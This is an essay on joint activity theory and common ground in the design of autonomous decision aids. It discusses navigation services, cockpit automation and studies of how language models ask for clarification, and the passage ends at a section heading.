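# Joint activity theory and the design of autonomous decision aids

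## What joint activity is and what it asks of those who take part

Joint activity theory describes what people must do to coordinate when each person's actions depend on the actions of the others. Its central ideas come from the psychologist Herbert Clark (1996), who argued in *Using language* that two people hold a conversation together, much as they waltz or paddle a canoe, and tried to work out what this requires of each of them. Gary Klein, Paul Feltovich, Jeffrey Bradshaw and David Woods, who study how people work with complex technology, extended Clark's account to teams of many kinds and to automation. Their manuscript, *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (June 2004), was published as a book chapter in 2005. Designers of robots have since used the theory to decide how a machine must behave for a person to coordinate with it.

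An autonomous decision aid is a machine that assesses a situation itself and either recommends an action or acts unless someone stops it. For example, a navigation service estimates which roads are clear and recommends a route, which the driver may follow or ignore. Automatic emergency braking detects that a collision is close and applies the brakes, though in many cars the driver can override it. The operator is the person who works with the aid and must act or answer for the action. In both examples, the operator is the driver.

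How well an operator does depends on more than the accuracy of the aid. Klein and colleagues give the example of a traveller who asks a navigation service for directions. The service may correctly find the fastest route, the shortest route, or one that avoids highways every time. But to find the least confusing route, it would need information about which parts of the area the traveller already knows and which landmarks he or she would recognise. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue more generally that people and machines do well together on difficult problems only if they can coordinate and draw on the distinct knowledge and abilities of each. They add that many such systems perform adequately only because the people in them make up for uncommunicative machines.

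A simulator study by Sarter and Woods, which Klein and colleagues describe, provides some numerical evidence for the claim. Each pilot had programmed the flight automation for an approach to one runway, with altitude limits at several points on the way down. Air traffic control then switched the flight to a parallel runway. When the pilot entered the change, the software deleted the altitude limits, as designed, even though they still applied. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed the deletion, 12 noticed too late to keep the aircraft within the limits, and 2 noticed in time. Because the study covers one scenario with one cockpit system, it shows that experienced operators can fail in this way but not how often they do. Nothing had malfunctioned, but the pilot and the automation were working from different information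 about the descent, which is the kind of problem joint activity theory addresses.

### Clark's account and its extension to teams

Clark defines a joint action as one that several people carry out in coordination with each other. His example is Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers dancing a waltz. If they danced the same steps in separate rooms or at separate times, there would be no waltz. He treats speech as a joint action too. A speaker cannot get a listener to understand by talking alone, because the listener has to attend, take in the words and gestures, and try to work out what the speaker means while the speaker is still talking. Both know this and adjust to each other.

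A joint activity is made up of such joint actions, as a dance is made up of sequences. It may last a minute, like a purchase at a shop counter, or years, like the writing of a paper by two researchers. People coordinate it in phases, each with an entry, a body of action and an exit. The exit tends to cause the most difficulty. The parties to a joint action want evidence that they have finished one step before they start the next, just as a person who presses a lift button wants to see a light come on.

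Klein and colleagues saw a risk in building a theory of teamwork on conversation alone. Conversation is a good model of turn-taking, but not of split-second timing, following a plan or taking orders from a leader. So they also looked at relay races, driving in traffic and the coaching of high school football. Traffic fit poorly with existing definitions of coordination, including one Klein published in 2001, which required a common goal and a script that everyone understands. Drivers on a highway have no common goal beyond each one's own safety, follow no plan and will probably never meet, yet they mostly coordinate well at high speed.

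Joint activity has two criteria. The parties must intend to work together, and their actions must be interdependent, so that what each does depends in some significant way on what the other does. Interdependence is missing when two musicians play the same piece in different rooms, when two authors write half a paper each and staple the halves together, or when army units keep to a common timetable but have no effect on one another. Klein and colleagues call such work parallel. The same distinction helps to sort decision aids. A printed sheet of directions cannot be a party to joint activity, since nothing the driver does will change it, whereas a navigation service that recalculates after a missed turn at least responds to the driver. Whether a machine can intend anything is a harder question, and Klein and colleagues concede a basic asymmetry here between people and machines.

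### The Basic Compact

Parties who intend to work together take on obligations, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. This is an agreement, usually tacit, to support coordination, repair misunderstandings and announce when one is dropping out. Each party must align its goals with the others' to some extent, which usually means that someone gives up a short-term personal aim for a longer-term one. The longer-term aim may belong to the group, as in a relay team, or to each person separately, as when drivers all want to get home safely. The parties must also acknowledge signals, show how they have understood them, and act predictably enough for others to plan around them.

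Their main illustration, adapted from work by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, is a convoy of two cars. Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way. Alice does, and she is going to a place near his house, so Bob can follow her. If Alice does not know that he is behind her, she may run a light or weave through traffic and lose him. Suppose instead that a friend tells Alice that Bob will follow, but Bob never learns whether she agreed. He might see her turn down a series of side streets, conclude that she is lost, and leave, and Alice would then circle back to look for him. Or Bob might take one wrong turn, and Alice might conclude that he now knows the way and drive off. Both would have acted sensibly given what they knew. If they had spoken before leaving, each would have owed the other a signal before heading off alone.

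The convoy also shows the sacrifices that the Compact requires. Alice has to slow down, watch her mirror, stay behind slow traffic that she could have passed, and refuse a shorter route because it is complicated. She accepts all this for Bob's benefit.

Klein and colleagues stress that the parties must keep renewing the Compact as they work, and that its strength varies. International peacekeeping missions may have trouble maintaining it across distance and culture, and some teams deliberately simplify their plans because they know they cannot manage complicated interactions. People may also have good reasons to leave the Compact. A driver rushing someone to hospital will break the ordinary rules of the road, and may switch on the emergency blinkers to warn others that the car is no longer predictable. Leaving does damage when one party gives no signal and the others carry on as if the Compact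 still held. A decision aid would do the equivalent if it stopped monitoring something, or reached the limit of what it can handle, without alerting the operator.

### Common ground

Common ground consists of the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and keep testing and repairing as they work. It lets them communicate in very few words. Klein and colleagues describe a senior anaesthetist who returns to an operating theatre during a case, looks at the monitors and remarks that the patient is "nice and tachycardic" (the heart is beating fast). The junior anaesthetist replies that this is better than nice and bradycardic (slow). From this exchange, which would mean almost nothing to an outsider, the senior doctor learns that the heart rate had fallen, that his colleague had treated it, and that the treatment had overshot in the safer direction for this kind of surgery.

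Following Clark, they divide common ground into three parts:

- Initial common ground is what the parties bring with them: general knowledge, the conventions of the task, and what they know of each other's training and habits.
- Public events so far are the history of the activity up to the present, including options that have gone for good. A surgeon cannot uncut tissue.
- The current state of the activity is the scene in front of the parties, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard.

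In the operating theatre, the senior doctor had the training and could read the monitors, but he had missed the events in between, and his colleague's reply told him about them. Klein and colleagues single out several parts of common ground: each party's role, skills and goals, the routines the team can carry out, and what they call stance, which includes fatigue, a sense of time pressure and competing priorities. They do not want everyone to know and think the same. Differences of view may improve the work because people have to reconcile them, though such differences also require more repair of common ground.

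What does it take for something to be shared, as opposed to merely known by both? Clark's chapter *Common ground* (1996), from the same book, contains an exact definition. Take a group of people, a proposition *p*, and some situation or event *b* that serves as a basis. Then *p* is common ground for the group if and only if:

1. each member has information that *b* holds;
2. *b* shows each of them that all of them have this information;
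3. *b* shows each of them that *p*.

Clark pictures himself and his son on a beach, looking together at a conch shell. The scene is the basis for their common ground because each of them is aware of it, it shows each that the other is aware of it too, and it shows both that there is a shell. Clark prefers this definition to a better-known one in which the father knows *p*, the son knows *p*, the father knows that the son knows *p*, and so on without end. For two people, that definition requires two statements at the first level, four at the second and eight at the third, and nobody could hold the whole series in mind.

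The second condition is the easiest to overlook. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which everyone shared one large map display. When a critical event appeared on it, the brigade commander saw it but could not tell whether a certain member of his staff had, so he radioed the man to point it out. The display showed both men the same information but gave neither any evidence of what the other had noticed. Klein and colleagues conclude that a shared picture can help people compare their understanding of events but does not produce common ground by itself.

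Clark also concludes that only an all-knowing observer could say what two people's common ground really is. The people themselves act on their own beliefs about it, and those beliefs can differ without either of them noticing. He imagines taking the shell for a snail shell while his son takes it for a conch, each assuming that they agree. They discover the mistake only when he later mentions the snail shell and his son asks, "What snail shell?"

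### The joint action ladder

People therefore need evidence, as they go along, that they have understood one another. Clark and his co-workers call the process of obtaining it grounding. Clark and Brennan (1991) point out in *Grounding in Communication* that a lack of complaint is poor evidence, because a listener who has heard nothing will not complain either. Speakers look instead for positive signs, such as a nod or an "uh huh", a next remark that makes sense as a reply, or unbroken attention. Both parties need only believe that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes", and this standard is higher for a contract than for gossip.

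Klein and colleagues set out the evidence as a joint action ladder with four rungs, all of which the recipient of a message must climb for it to move the work forward. In their example, one co-author e-mails another. The recipient must first attend to the message, which he will not do if a virus has disabled his mail. He must then perceive what is in it, rather than open it in a hurry and skip the detail. Third, he must understand it. Fourth, he must act on it, if only by replying that he cannot open the attachment.

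Clark's own top level is slightly different. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, describe it as getting the other person to consider what the speaker proposes. A listener who hears a question, understands it and declines to answer has therefore still reached the top level. This version suits decision aids better, because an operator who considers a recommendation and rejects it has still coordinated successfully with the aid.

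Evidence of a higher rung on the ladder is evidence of all the rungs below it. If a colleague answers a question sensibly, he has understood it, and so he must have read it. Inferring downward like this is usually safe, but inferring upward is risky, because a message that was sent may not have arrived, and one that arrived may have meant something else to the person who read it. People still infer upward all the time, because they would get nothing done if they checked everything.

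Clark and Krych measured how much such evidence helps. They asked pairs of Stanford students to build ten small Lego models, each of six to eight blocks. A director, who had the finished model, gave instructions to a builder, who put the blocks together. When the director could see the builder's workspace, a model took 90 seconds on average. When a low barrier hid the workspace, it took 194 seconds, and the pair used more than twice as many words. Checking accounted for a large part of the difference. In the model that Clark and Krych timed closely, checks on whether a block was in the right place took 21 per cent of the time with the workspace hidden and 5 per cent with it visible. Whether the partners could see each other's faces made no measurable difference.

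Errors followed a different pattern. Pairs who could talk got few models wrong whether or not the director could see the blocks, and they got 5 per cent wrong when the workspace was hidden. Ten other directors recorded instructions for builders to follow later. These builders got 39 per cent of the models wrong, although they could stop and rewind the tape as often as they liked. A second builder who tried the worst set of recordings got nine models out of ten wrong, which suggests that the instructions were mainly at fault. Every director had the correct model on the table, but without a builder to watch or listen to, they could not tell which of their descriptions would fail.

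The experiment clearly shows that a source can have the right answer and its user can still end up with the wrong result. However, it studied people instructing other people. Applying the finding to a decision aid assumes that an operator needs the same kind of exchange with a machine, which the experiment did not test.

### How common ground breaks down

Klein and colleagues think that loss of common ground is inevitable, whatever procedures a team adopts. Team members may have little experience of working together. They may have different data, or no clear reason for the orders they receive. They may not realise that a colleague is overloaded, or they may lose contact and handle the loss badly. The cause that Klein and colleagues examine most closely is confusion over who knows what, which they call the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. It runs as follows:

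1. A believes that B knows something.
2. B does not know it, and does not know that he is supposed to.
3. B therefore does not ask.
4. A takes the absence of a question as confirmation that B knows.

A's only evidence is B's silence, and B would have been just as silent if B had known. A then interprets whatever B says and does in light of the false belief. When something does not fit, A explains it away, which takes A further from what B actually thinks. This continues until something happens that A cannot explain away. Klein and colleagues remark that people's usual first thought then is that the other person must be stupid or crazy.

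In one case, researchers used a flight simulator to give an airline crew a fuel leak from a tank in one wing. The leak was modelled on a real event but was so unlikely that the crew suspected the gauge. The captain reasoned that if fuel was escaping, that wing would be getting lighter and the aircraft would handle differently. He asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no. That seemed to point to a faulty gauge, and the crew needed another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

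In the debriefing, the captain and the flight engineer watched the video and thought they had found the culprit. The first officer asked to see the tape again. He said the aircraft had been handling badly, and he had been so busy holding it level that he had lost track of the discussion. He had assumed the other two already knew about the leak. Because he was managing to keep the wings level, he had answered truthfully that he was not having trouble. The captain should have asked whether the aircraft was out of balance.

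The four steps fit the captain's side of this exchange. He believed that the first officer knew what the question was for. The first officer did not know, and had no reason to think it had a special purpose, so he did not ask what the captain meant. The captain took his plain answer as an informed one. The first officer had attended to the question and perceived the words, and the captain inferred that he had also reached the higher rung of the ladder, understanding. The first officer was making the same kind of mistake about the captain.

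Joint activity can involve more than two parties. On a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami, the airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms and arranged a new route with the captain and air traffic control. He then turned to the roughly 30 other aircraft in his charge. Later the flight passed to another control centre, which rejected the change and put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain accepted this because he assumed the new controllers knew about the weather, but their data on it were incomplete. The dispatcher could have explained the reason for the change, but he did not know that the route had been reconsidered. The aircraft circled south of the storms until it ran low on fuel, and the crew then flew through the weather to land.

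One remedy is to have people repeat back what they have understood. Klein and colleagues recommend this to a degree, but a mishap of their own makes them doubt that it does much in general. Klein asked an assistant to send a colleague "the presentation" he had given in Scotland. She sent the slides, but Klein had meant everything he used that day, including the handouts for an exercise. Repeating the request back would not have revealed the mistake, because the assistant would have mentioned the handouts only if she had been unsure about them, and then she would simply have asked. They think it would have helped if Klein had explained that the colleague was going to run the same session in Vienna. Klein and colleagues chose all of these incidents because they show the pattern well, so the incidents are good evidence that the pattern exists but no evidence of how common it is.

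The loss of the altitude limits from the cockpit automation follows the same steps, with a machine in place of B. The pilot assumed that the automation still held the limits, but it no longer did. It was not designed to prompt the pilot for them, so the lack of a prompt seemed to confirm the assumption. This is an automation surprise, an event in which a machine does something its operator did not expect and cannot readily explain.

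### The costs of coordination

All this signalling and checking takes time and effort. Coordination cost is the part of the work that goes into working together, as distinct from the task itself, although the line between them can blur. (Klein and colleagues ask which part of a waltz would be the teamwork.) Drawing on earlier studies, they name four kinds, each of which a driver with a navigation service will recognise:

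- Synchronization cost is time lost while one party waits for another to finish. The driver slows before a junction because the service is still recalculating.
- Communication cost is the effort of handing over information. The driver types in an address, listens to instructions and glances at the screen.
- Redirection cost is time and energy spent going the wrong way after a change of direction, before everyone has heard of it. The driver has picked a new destination and covers another mile toward the old one.
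- Diagnosis cost is the extra work of finding out what went wrong when several parties had a hand in it. The car is in the wrong street, and the cause may be the map, the position signal or the driver's last turn.

This kind of overhead limits how far it is useful to divide work. Four runners are a sensible number for a 400-metre relay. Twenty-four would each be fresher, but the team would lose more time in the handoffs than it gained from running faster.

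Putting effort into common ground early lets people be brief later, and signalling too little makes a breakdown more likely. It also matters how the effort is shared. Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation try to limit the total effort of both parties, not just their own. A speaker will offer a rough description and let the listener help finish it, since this takes the pair less effort than producing a perfect sentence. Badly designed machines leave all the effort to the operator. Klein and colleagues mention physicians who must watch a monitor for thirty seconds to gauge the effect of an anaesthetic, and who have to trick the system into showing measures they could once see at a glance.

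### Observability, predictability and directability

Designers need more specific advice than "maintain common ground." Researchers have condensed the theory into a short list of requirements, which has changed over time.

Christoffersen and Woods named two requirements in 2002, observability and directability. Observability means that users can see what an automated agent is doing and what it will do next, in relation to the process it is working on. Directability means that they can redirect it fluently when they see a need to intervene. Klein and colleagues listed interpredictability, common ground and directability. Interpredictability means that each party can forecast the others' actions reasonably well, including how long they will take and how hard they will be. Shared routines help a great deal with this because they make even inaction informative. If a colleague always does X on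 seeing Y and has not done X, there is presumably no Y.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, present a method for designing robots that work with people, and the method rests on three requirements:

- Observability is the degree to which each party can see and interpret the other's relevant status, knowledge and intentions.
- Predictability is the degree to which each party can rely on expectations of what the other will do.
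- Directability is the degree to which each party can change what the other is doing as conditions and priorities change. It covers commands, and also suggestions and warnings.

Common ground is no longer on the list, but Johnson and colleagues keep the concept and use it differently. They begin from interdependence, the relationships by which parties manage what they need from each other or can usefully offer each other, and argue that these relationships determine which knowledge the parties have to share. The designer then derives common ground from the work, and observability is one means of providing it. Klein and colleagues had already regarded the various forms of observability as ways to strengthen common ground. Predictability was also partly present in 2002, since Christoffersen and Woods counted a view of what the machine will do next as part of observability.

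A more substantial change is that each requirement now applies in both directions. In the 2002 version, the user observes and directs the machine. Johnson and colleagues say the machine should also be able to pick up the operator's signals, take the operator's likely actions into account, and influence what the operator does, for example with a warning.

They also relate their three requirements to the ten challenges for making automation a "team player" that Klein, Woods and others published in 2004. The table shows where they place each challenge.

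| Requirement | Challenges from the 2004 list |
|---|---|
| Observability | 5. Revealing status and intentions; 6. Interpreting signals; 9. Managing attention |
| Predictability | 1. Entering into a Basic Compact; 2. Modelling the other participants adequately; 3. Being mutually predictable |
| Directability | 4. Being directable; 7. Negotiating goals |
| Not assigned | 8. Taking a collaborative approach to planning and autonomy; 10. Controlling the costs of joint activity |

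The fit is loose in places. Johnson and colleagues put the Basic Compact under predictability because agreeing in advance makes behaviour easier to predict. That is true of Alice and Bob, but it leaves out the commitment to notice and repair misunderstandings, which Klein and colleagues treated as half of the Compact's purpose. Johnson and colleagues leave the eighth challenge unassigned because, they say, collaboration is part of their whole method.

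The omission of cost is more awkward, because the operator has to read every signal that makes an aid more observable. Johnson and colleagues say that they do not deal with cost directly, though they expect an analysis of interdependence to show designers where better coordination would help most. They do advise designers to provide enough observability, predictability and directability to support the relationships the work requires, rather than as much as possible, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Clark and Brennan had set the same standard for conversation, where people stop checking once they have understood each other well enough for their purpose.

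## Whether a machine can be a party to joint activity

Designers can assess any machine by whether its operator can see, predict and redirect what it does. The Basic Compact is a tacit agreement to support coordination, so it also requires parties who can intend to keep it. Researchers disagree about whether a machine can be such a party, and about whether designers should talk as if it were. The practical question is how much of the work of catching misunderstandings an operator can safely leave to the aid.

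### Collaborator or assistant

William Clancey, a computer scientist who has studied astronauts and field scientists at work, thinks that a machine cannot be a collaborator. Klein and colleagues report his argument that joint work between people and software is too shallow to count as collaboration, because the software pursues goals that someone has constructed for it. People have projects, which in Clancey's sense are more than jobs or tasks. A geologist's research programme, for example, is part of who she is and wants to become, and it gives her reasons to argue about the work or to pull out of it. Clancey believes that having a project takes a kind of consciousness that machines lack. A machine without a project of its own cannot share one, so he calls it an assistant. He also doubts that people would always want more than an assistant, since a manager and an administrative assistant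 do not usually decide together which letters to write.

Klein and colleagues concede most of this. In 2004 they wrote that no existing or prospective automation could enter fully into the kind of Compact that people make with each other. A machine would have to understand and accept the joint goals and its own role, signal when it could not or would not carry on, and understand the same signals from others. They thought some future machines might, at best, join a team the way a young child can. A child can help, but takes instructions literally, misses much of what is going on and is poor at anticipating what others will need, so the adults plan around these limits.

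Klein and colleagues still use the words "teamwork" and "collaboration" because they think the comparison helps designers to prevent surprises. In the case of the deleted altitude limits, a human colleague who heard about the change of runway would have kept applying them, since both pilots would know that the change did not affect the limits. Asking what a colleague would have done reveals this problem, which checking the software against its specification would have missed. Klein and colleagues do not want designers to copy people for the sake of it, which they compare to insisting that aeroplanes flap their wings because birds do.

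Clancey is arguing about what is true of machines, while Klein and colleagues are defending a way of thinking that they find useful, so both could be right. But Klein and colleagues need evidence that designers who think in terms of teamwork build better aids, and they offer examples but no comparison with other approaches.

### The least confusing route

Their example of the navigation service and the least confusing route illustrates the asymmetry between people and machines. Suppose one route has three turns, all at large junctions, and another has seven turns but passes a local school. A visitor would find the first less confusing, but someone who grew up in the area might prefer the second. A designer could define "least confusing" as "fewest turns", but the service would then recommend the same route to both.

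A record of this driver's past journeys would help a little, though it shows where the car has been and not what the driver noticed. The service could also ask whether he knows the school. If he says yes, the service has some basis for using the school in its directions, and he has some basis for expecting it to. He may still have a different school in mind. A friend giving directions might hear the hesitation in his voice and describe the building. Klein and colleagues conclude that where a machine cannot do this, the operator has to compensate with his own grasp of nuance and of the machine's shortcomings. Here, the driver would have to look over the route before setting off and change it himself.

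### The case for treating the aid as a tool

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who works on user interfaces, rejects the vocabulary of teams. *Hitting the Books*, an extract from one of his books, responds to the 2004 list of ten challenges for making automation a team player. He grants that a perfect teammate sounds appealing, but he doubts that designers can deliver one and expects users to feel misled. He prefers "tele-bots", meaning devices that a person controls. His lecture slides list navigation choices and spelling correction under "supertool", and implanted pacemakers under "active appliance". Shneiderman therefore treats the navigation system as a good example of a tool, while Klein and colleagues regard it as a poor team player.

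One of his reasons is that only people are legally and morally responsible, and an operator who thinks of the aid as a colleague may come to feel that it is partly to blame. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan makes a similar point in SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*. He warns that people who treat robots as peers may expect them to take responsibility, become attached to them and misuse them as a result, or form wrong beliefs about what they are for. Another concern is that designers who picture a teammate will imitate human abilities instead of using what computers do better, such as searching huge databases or sensing what people cannot.

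People respond to being told that they are on a team with a machine. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) report a laboratory experiment with 56 people, in which participants who were told they were interdependent with a computer felt affiliated with it as a team. Designers could use such a label to encourage affiliation, but it could work just as well for a computer that fulfilled none of a teammate's duties. The experiment was also short, so it does not show that the feeling would survive a serious failure. A robot without humanlike mental models or a sense of self may let people down in ways that a human colleague would not, and they may then reject it. Some critics therefore advise designers to find another structure for groups of people and robots. The question has become more pressing now that companies sell "AI co-pilots", since Communications of the ACM points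 out that the name implies a technological partner.

Hagemann, Rieth and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teams*, argue for machines as teammates in work such as firefighting and disaster relief, where plans change quickly and standard procedures may no longer apply. A machine that only waits for commands is of limited use there, so they want one that can adjust to shifting goals, notice when collaboration has broken down, and ask its teammates for help when it cannot cope alone. They admit that grasping a teammate's intentions is "much easier said than done". They also recommend that people and machines use closed-loop communication, in which the receiver repeats a message and the sender confirms it. But they note that nobody had studied its effects in teams of people and AI, and that people might find it disruptive. The article therefore lists what a machine teammate would need but offers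 little evidence that anyone can build one.

The tool view also has difficulty with machines that act on their own assessment. A driver hardly controls automatic emergency braking from moment to moment. The system is closer to an active appliance such as a pacemaker, but a driver, unlike a pacemaker's owner, has to steer while it works. The driver needs to know what the system is about to do and how to override it, whatever the designer calls it. Shneiderman's argument is a good reason to be careful with the word "teammate", but the driver and the brakes still depend on each other.

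### Doubts about common ground itself

Koschmann and LeBaron (2003), in *Reconsidering Common Ground*, questioned an assumption behind the dispute so far, that the theory at least works for people. They tried to apply Clark's account of grounding to a fragment of a recorded abdominal operation performed with an endoscopic camera. After running into difficulties, they concluded that common ground was a confusing metaphor that explained little, and they advised researchers to describe joint activity without it.

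Koschmann (2016) returned to the subject in *The Trouble with Common Ground*, arguing that Clark's definition does not adequately explain how meaning emerges for each person as one turn follows another. He suggested starting instead from the sociologist Alfred Schütz's idea of motive coordination, in which one person's purpose in asking a question becomes the other person's reason for answering it.

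The criticism of common ground draws on one fragment of one operation, so it cannot show that the concept is useless everywhere, but it matters for design. Clark accepted that only an all-knowing observer could say what two parties' common ground is. If so, nobody can test a requirement that "the operator and the aid shall have common ground about the fuel state". A designer can test whether the aid displays the fuel figure it is using, whether the operator can report that figure correctly, and whether the operator notices when it changes. The concept may still help the designer think of these requirements, but common ground should not itself be a requirement.

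### What language models change

When Klein and colleagues wrote, a web navigation service could not hold a conversation about which school the driver meant. Language models, which generate text in response to what a person writes, can do so easily. In a 2025 encyclopedia entry also titled *Common ground*, Clark calls such machines "nonstandard agents". Two friends can rely on their shared experiences, and two doctors on what doctors know. A chatbot has no life history or profession, so a physicist has to wonder whether it can discuss quarks as a colleague would. Many models now can, but she cannot infer this from shared training, as she could with a colleague. Clark thinks that people cope by pretending that the chatbot is a real agent of an unusual kind.

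Memory across conversations might supply some of the missing history, but *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) discusses how an assistant may lose what the parties had settled when it compresses a conversation into stored notes to retrieve in a later session.

Researchers can measure more directly whether models perform grounding acts, which are the things people do to establish common ground, such as asking what someone meant, acknowledging a message or asking a follow-up question. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 300 conversations from teaching, emotional support and persuasion. At each point where the human expert had spoken, they had GPT-3.5 write a reply to the same preceding conversation. On average, the model's replies were 77.5 per cent less likely than the experts' to contain a grounding act. In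 emotional support, people asked a follow-up question in 28 per cent of their turns and the model in 11 per cent. People asked for clarification in 3 per cent of these turns, and the model never did.

Shaikh and colleagues partly blame training that rewards the answers people prefer, but their results are mixed. In the emotional support conversations, this training cut one open model's follow-up questions from 20 to 16 per cent of turns but raised its acknowledgements from 12 to 19 per cent.

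A later study used real conversations. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, compared the logs of two chat services with conversations in which a person played the assistant. The models asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their turns, while their users did so in 6 per cent. This looks like a failing peculiar to machines, but the human assistants also asked for clarification in only 2 per cent of their turns. The differences elsewhere are more telling:

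| Share of turns | Language model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant gives more than the user reasonably asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |

Users of the models also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, whereas users with a human assistant asked only 1.7 times as many as the assistant. The conversations covered different tasks, so the ratios can't be compared exactly, but users generally did most of the repair work.

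The same researchers built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 real opening requests. Some, such as "I need to remove a heart", can't be answered well without asking for more detail. A model scores by asking a question when one is needed and answering directly when it is not. The models tested averaged 23 per cent, worse than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The models were right 96 per cent of the time when no question was needed and 2 per cent of the time when one was.

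Shaikh and colleagues raised a small model's score to 54 per cent by adding a program that predicted trouble and prompted the model to ask questions. The gain is probably overstated, because they had used similar programs to select the test requests. Still, it suggests that the models scored low more because they tended not to ask questions than because they were unable to. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and assistants have since begun to ask more often.

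Asking more questions is only useful if the answers change what the model does. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that a model can produce grounding acts by repeating a partner's words, without any shared plan or goal, and that successful joint action is better evidence of common ground. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind, closely following an experiment that Clark helped to devise in the 1980s. A director described 12 pictures of baskets in order, and a matcher, who had the same 12 pictures and four others, tried to put the 12 in that order. Each pair did this four times with the same baskets. Either role could be filled by a person or by GPT-5.2, then the newest frontier model.

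Pairs of people got about 80 per cent right in the first round and over 90 per cent by the fourth, using fewer words each time. One pair settled on calling a basket the "scary rodent". When the model directed a person, accuracy started at 85 per cent and then fell by about 15 percentage points a round. The model kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked, and sometimes took the baskets in the wrong order. When a person directed the model, accuracy started lowest and did not improve, although these pairs used the most words. The model often repeated a description in full and asked for confirmation whether or not there was doubt, and it sometimes chose the wrong basket even after receiving a helpful answer.

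Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model showed no ability to build common ground, but that may be too strong. To keep replies quick, they had turned off the model's ability to reason before answering. With reasoning on, pairs of models scored between 83 and 100 per cent in every round, which left little room for improvement. However, Zeng and colleagues ran each of these versions at most twice, without human participants. They also cite an experiment by Jones and others in which pairs of people and pairs of models both improved with practice, while pairs of one person and one model did poorly. The evidence for trouble is therefore strongest in these mixed pairs, which are the ones that matter for a decision aid.

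Even a well-chosen question can have a bad effect on the operator. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an assistant whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half of the participants first answered two clarifying questions. In one scenario, someone needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether he wanted to install it himself, and then recommend a lock that met that preference but would take two weeks to arrive.

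People who had answered questions felt better understood. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the assistant's answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52 per cent of faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39 per cent. They were also more likely to accept correct answers. This was partly justified, because the answers they received reflected their stated preferences while the others received a random choice, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a better fit. But people who were asked questions accepted 60 per cent of answers when the fault was in a part of the decision that a question had touched on, and 43 per cent when it was elsewhere. They seem to have taken the assistant's grasp of a preference as evidence that it had also respected the requirement in the same part of the decision.

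### Who carries which duty

For a designer, Clancey's position means giving the aid well-defined jobs and leaving the purpose of the work to the operator. Shneiderman's means focusing on controls and displays, and making it clear that a person answers for the result. Klein and colleagues would add that the aid should send the signals a colleague would send, and Hagemann and colleagues that it should also look for breakdowns and help repair them. A designer could follow all of this advice. The positions conflict only if the operator is meant to rely on the aid to catch misunderstandings, and the experiments with language models give little support for relying on it that way. On present evidence, the duties divide roughly as follows.

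| Duty | What the designer can build in | What the operator must carry |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning goals | Questions about preferences and limits, and a display of those the aid has used | Deciding what the work is for, and checking the result against limits that matter |
| Acknowledging signals and showing how one has understood them | A statement of the specific value or action that the aid has taken from an instruction | Comparing it with what he or she meant, however fluent the reply |
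| Acting predictably | Consistent responses to the same situation | Learning where the aid's habits differ from a colleague's |
| Repairing misunderstandings | Questions when a request is ambiguous, and an easy way to correct the aid | Looking for errors that the aid has not raised |
| Announcing that one is dropping out | An automatic notice when a part fails or conditions pass a known limit | Watching for limits that the aid cannot detect |

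Engineers have the most experience with the last of these duties. Klein and colleagues describe software agents that work in groups under a general rule that an agent's failure must trigger a notice to the others, so programmers do not have to write a separate procedure for each kind of failure. The rule works only for failures the software can detect. A navigation service can alert the driver when it loses its position signal, but if a road closed this morning and nobody has updated the map, it will keep giving directions as usual.

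## Finding where the operator and the aid depend on each other

A driver who reaches the closed road can see the barrier and wants a new route. The navigation service could work one out, but it has no information about the barrier. A designer who had noticed this dependency in advance might have added a quick way to report a closed road. The next step in applying joint activity theory is to find such dependencies before anyone builds the aid, because the usual ways of planning automation tend to miss them.

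### Dividing up the work

Designers have traditionally broken a job into tasks and given each task to either a person or a machine, and they have long had lists to help them choose. The list in O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction* describes people as better at reasoning inductively and exercising judgement, and machines as better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly.

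Such a division does not specify how the operator and the aid will coordinate. The pilots who lost their altitude limits had a clear division of labour with their automation. The pilot chose the approach, and the software kept the aircraft within the limits. This division stayed the same when the runway changed, so it would not have prompted a designer to ask how the pilot would learn that the limits had gone. Johnson and colleagues quote an older remark from organisation theory that if one takes the problem of assigning tasks literally, "problems of coordination are eliminated".

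Levels of automation refine the same idea. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale that runs from a person doing everything to a machine that decides and acts without consulting anyone. They were arguing against the belief that a system is either automated or not. Many people have since used the scale to guide design, although according to O'Reilly, Sheridan and Verplank never intended it for that purpose.

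A level specifies who decides and who acts. Consider two navigation services that recommend a route and leave the choice to the driver. One lists only the turns, while the other also shows which traffic jam it is avoiding and how old its information is. Both are at the same level, but a driver who has just heard on the radio that the jam has cleared can correct only the second. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) call levels "incomplete and insufficient" as a model for designing complex human-machine teams, largely because they do not adequately account for interdependence.

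Some systems change their level of autonomy while running, for example by taking over more of the work when the operator is busy. Johnson and colleagues had built systems of this kind for years. They found it hard to decide what to adjust and when, and to predict how an adjustment would affect everything else.

### The dispute over levels of automation

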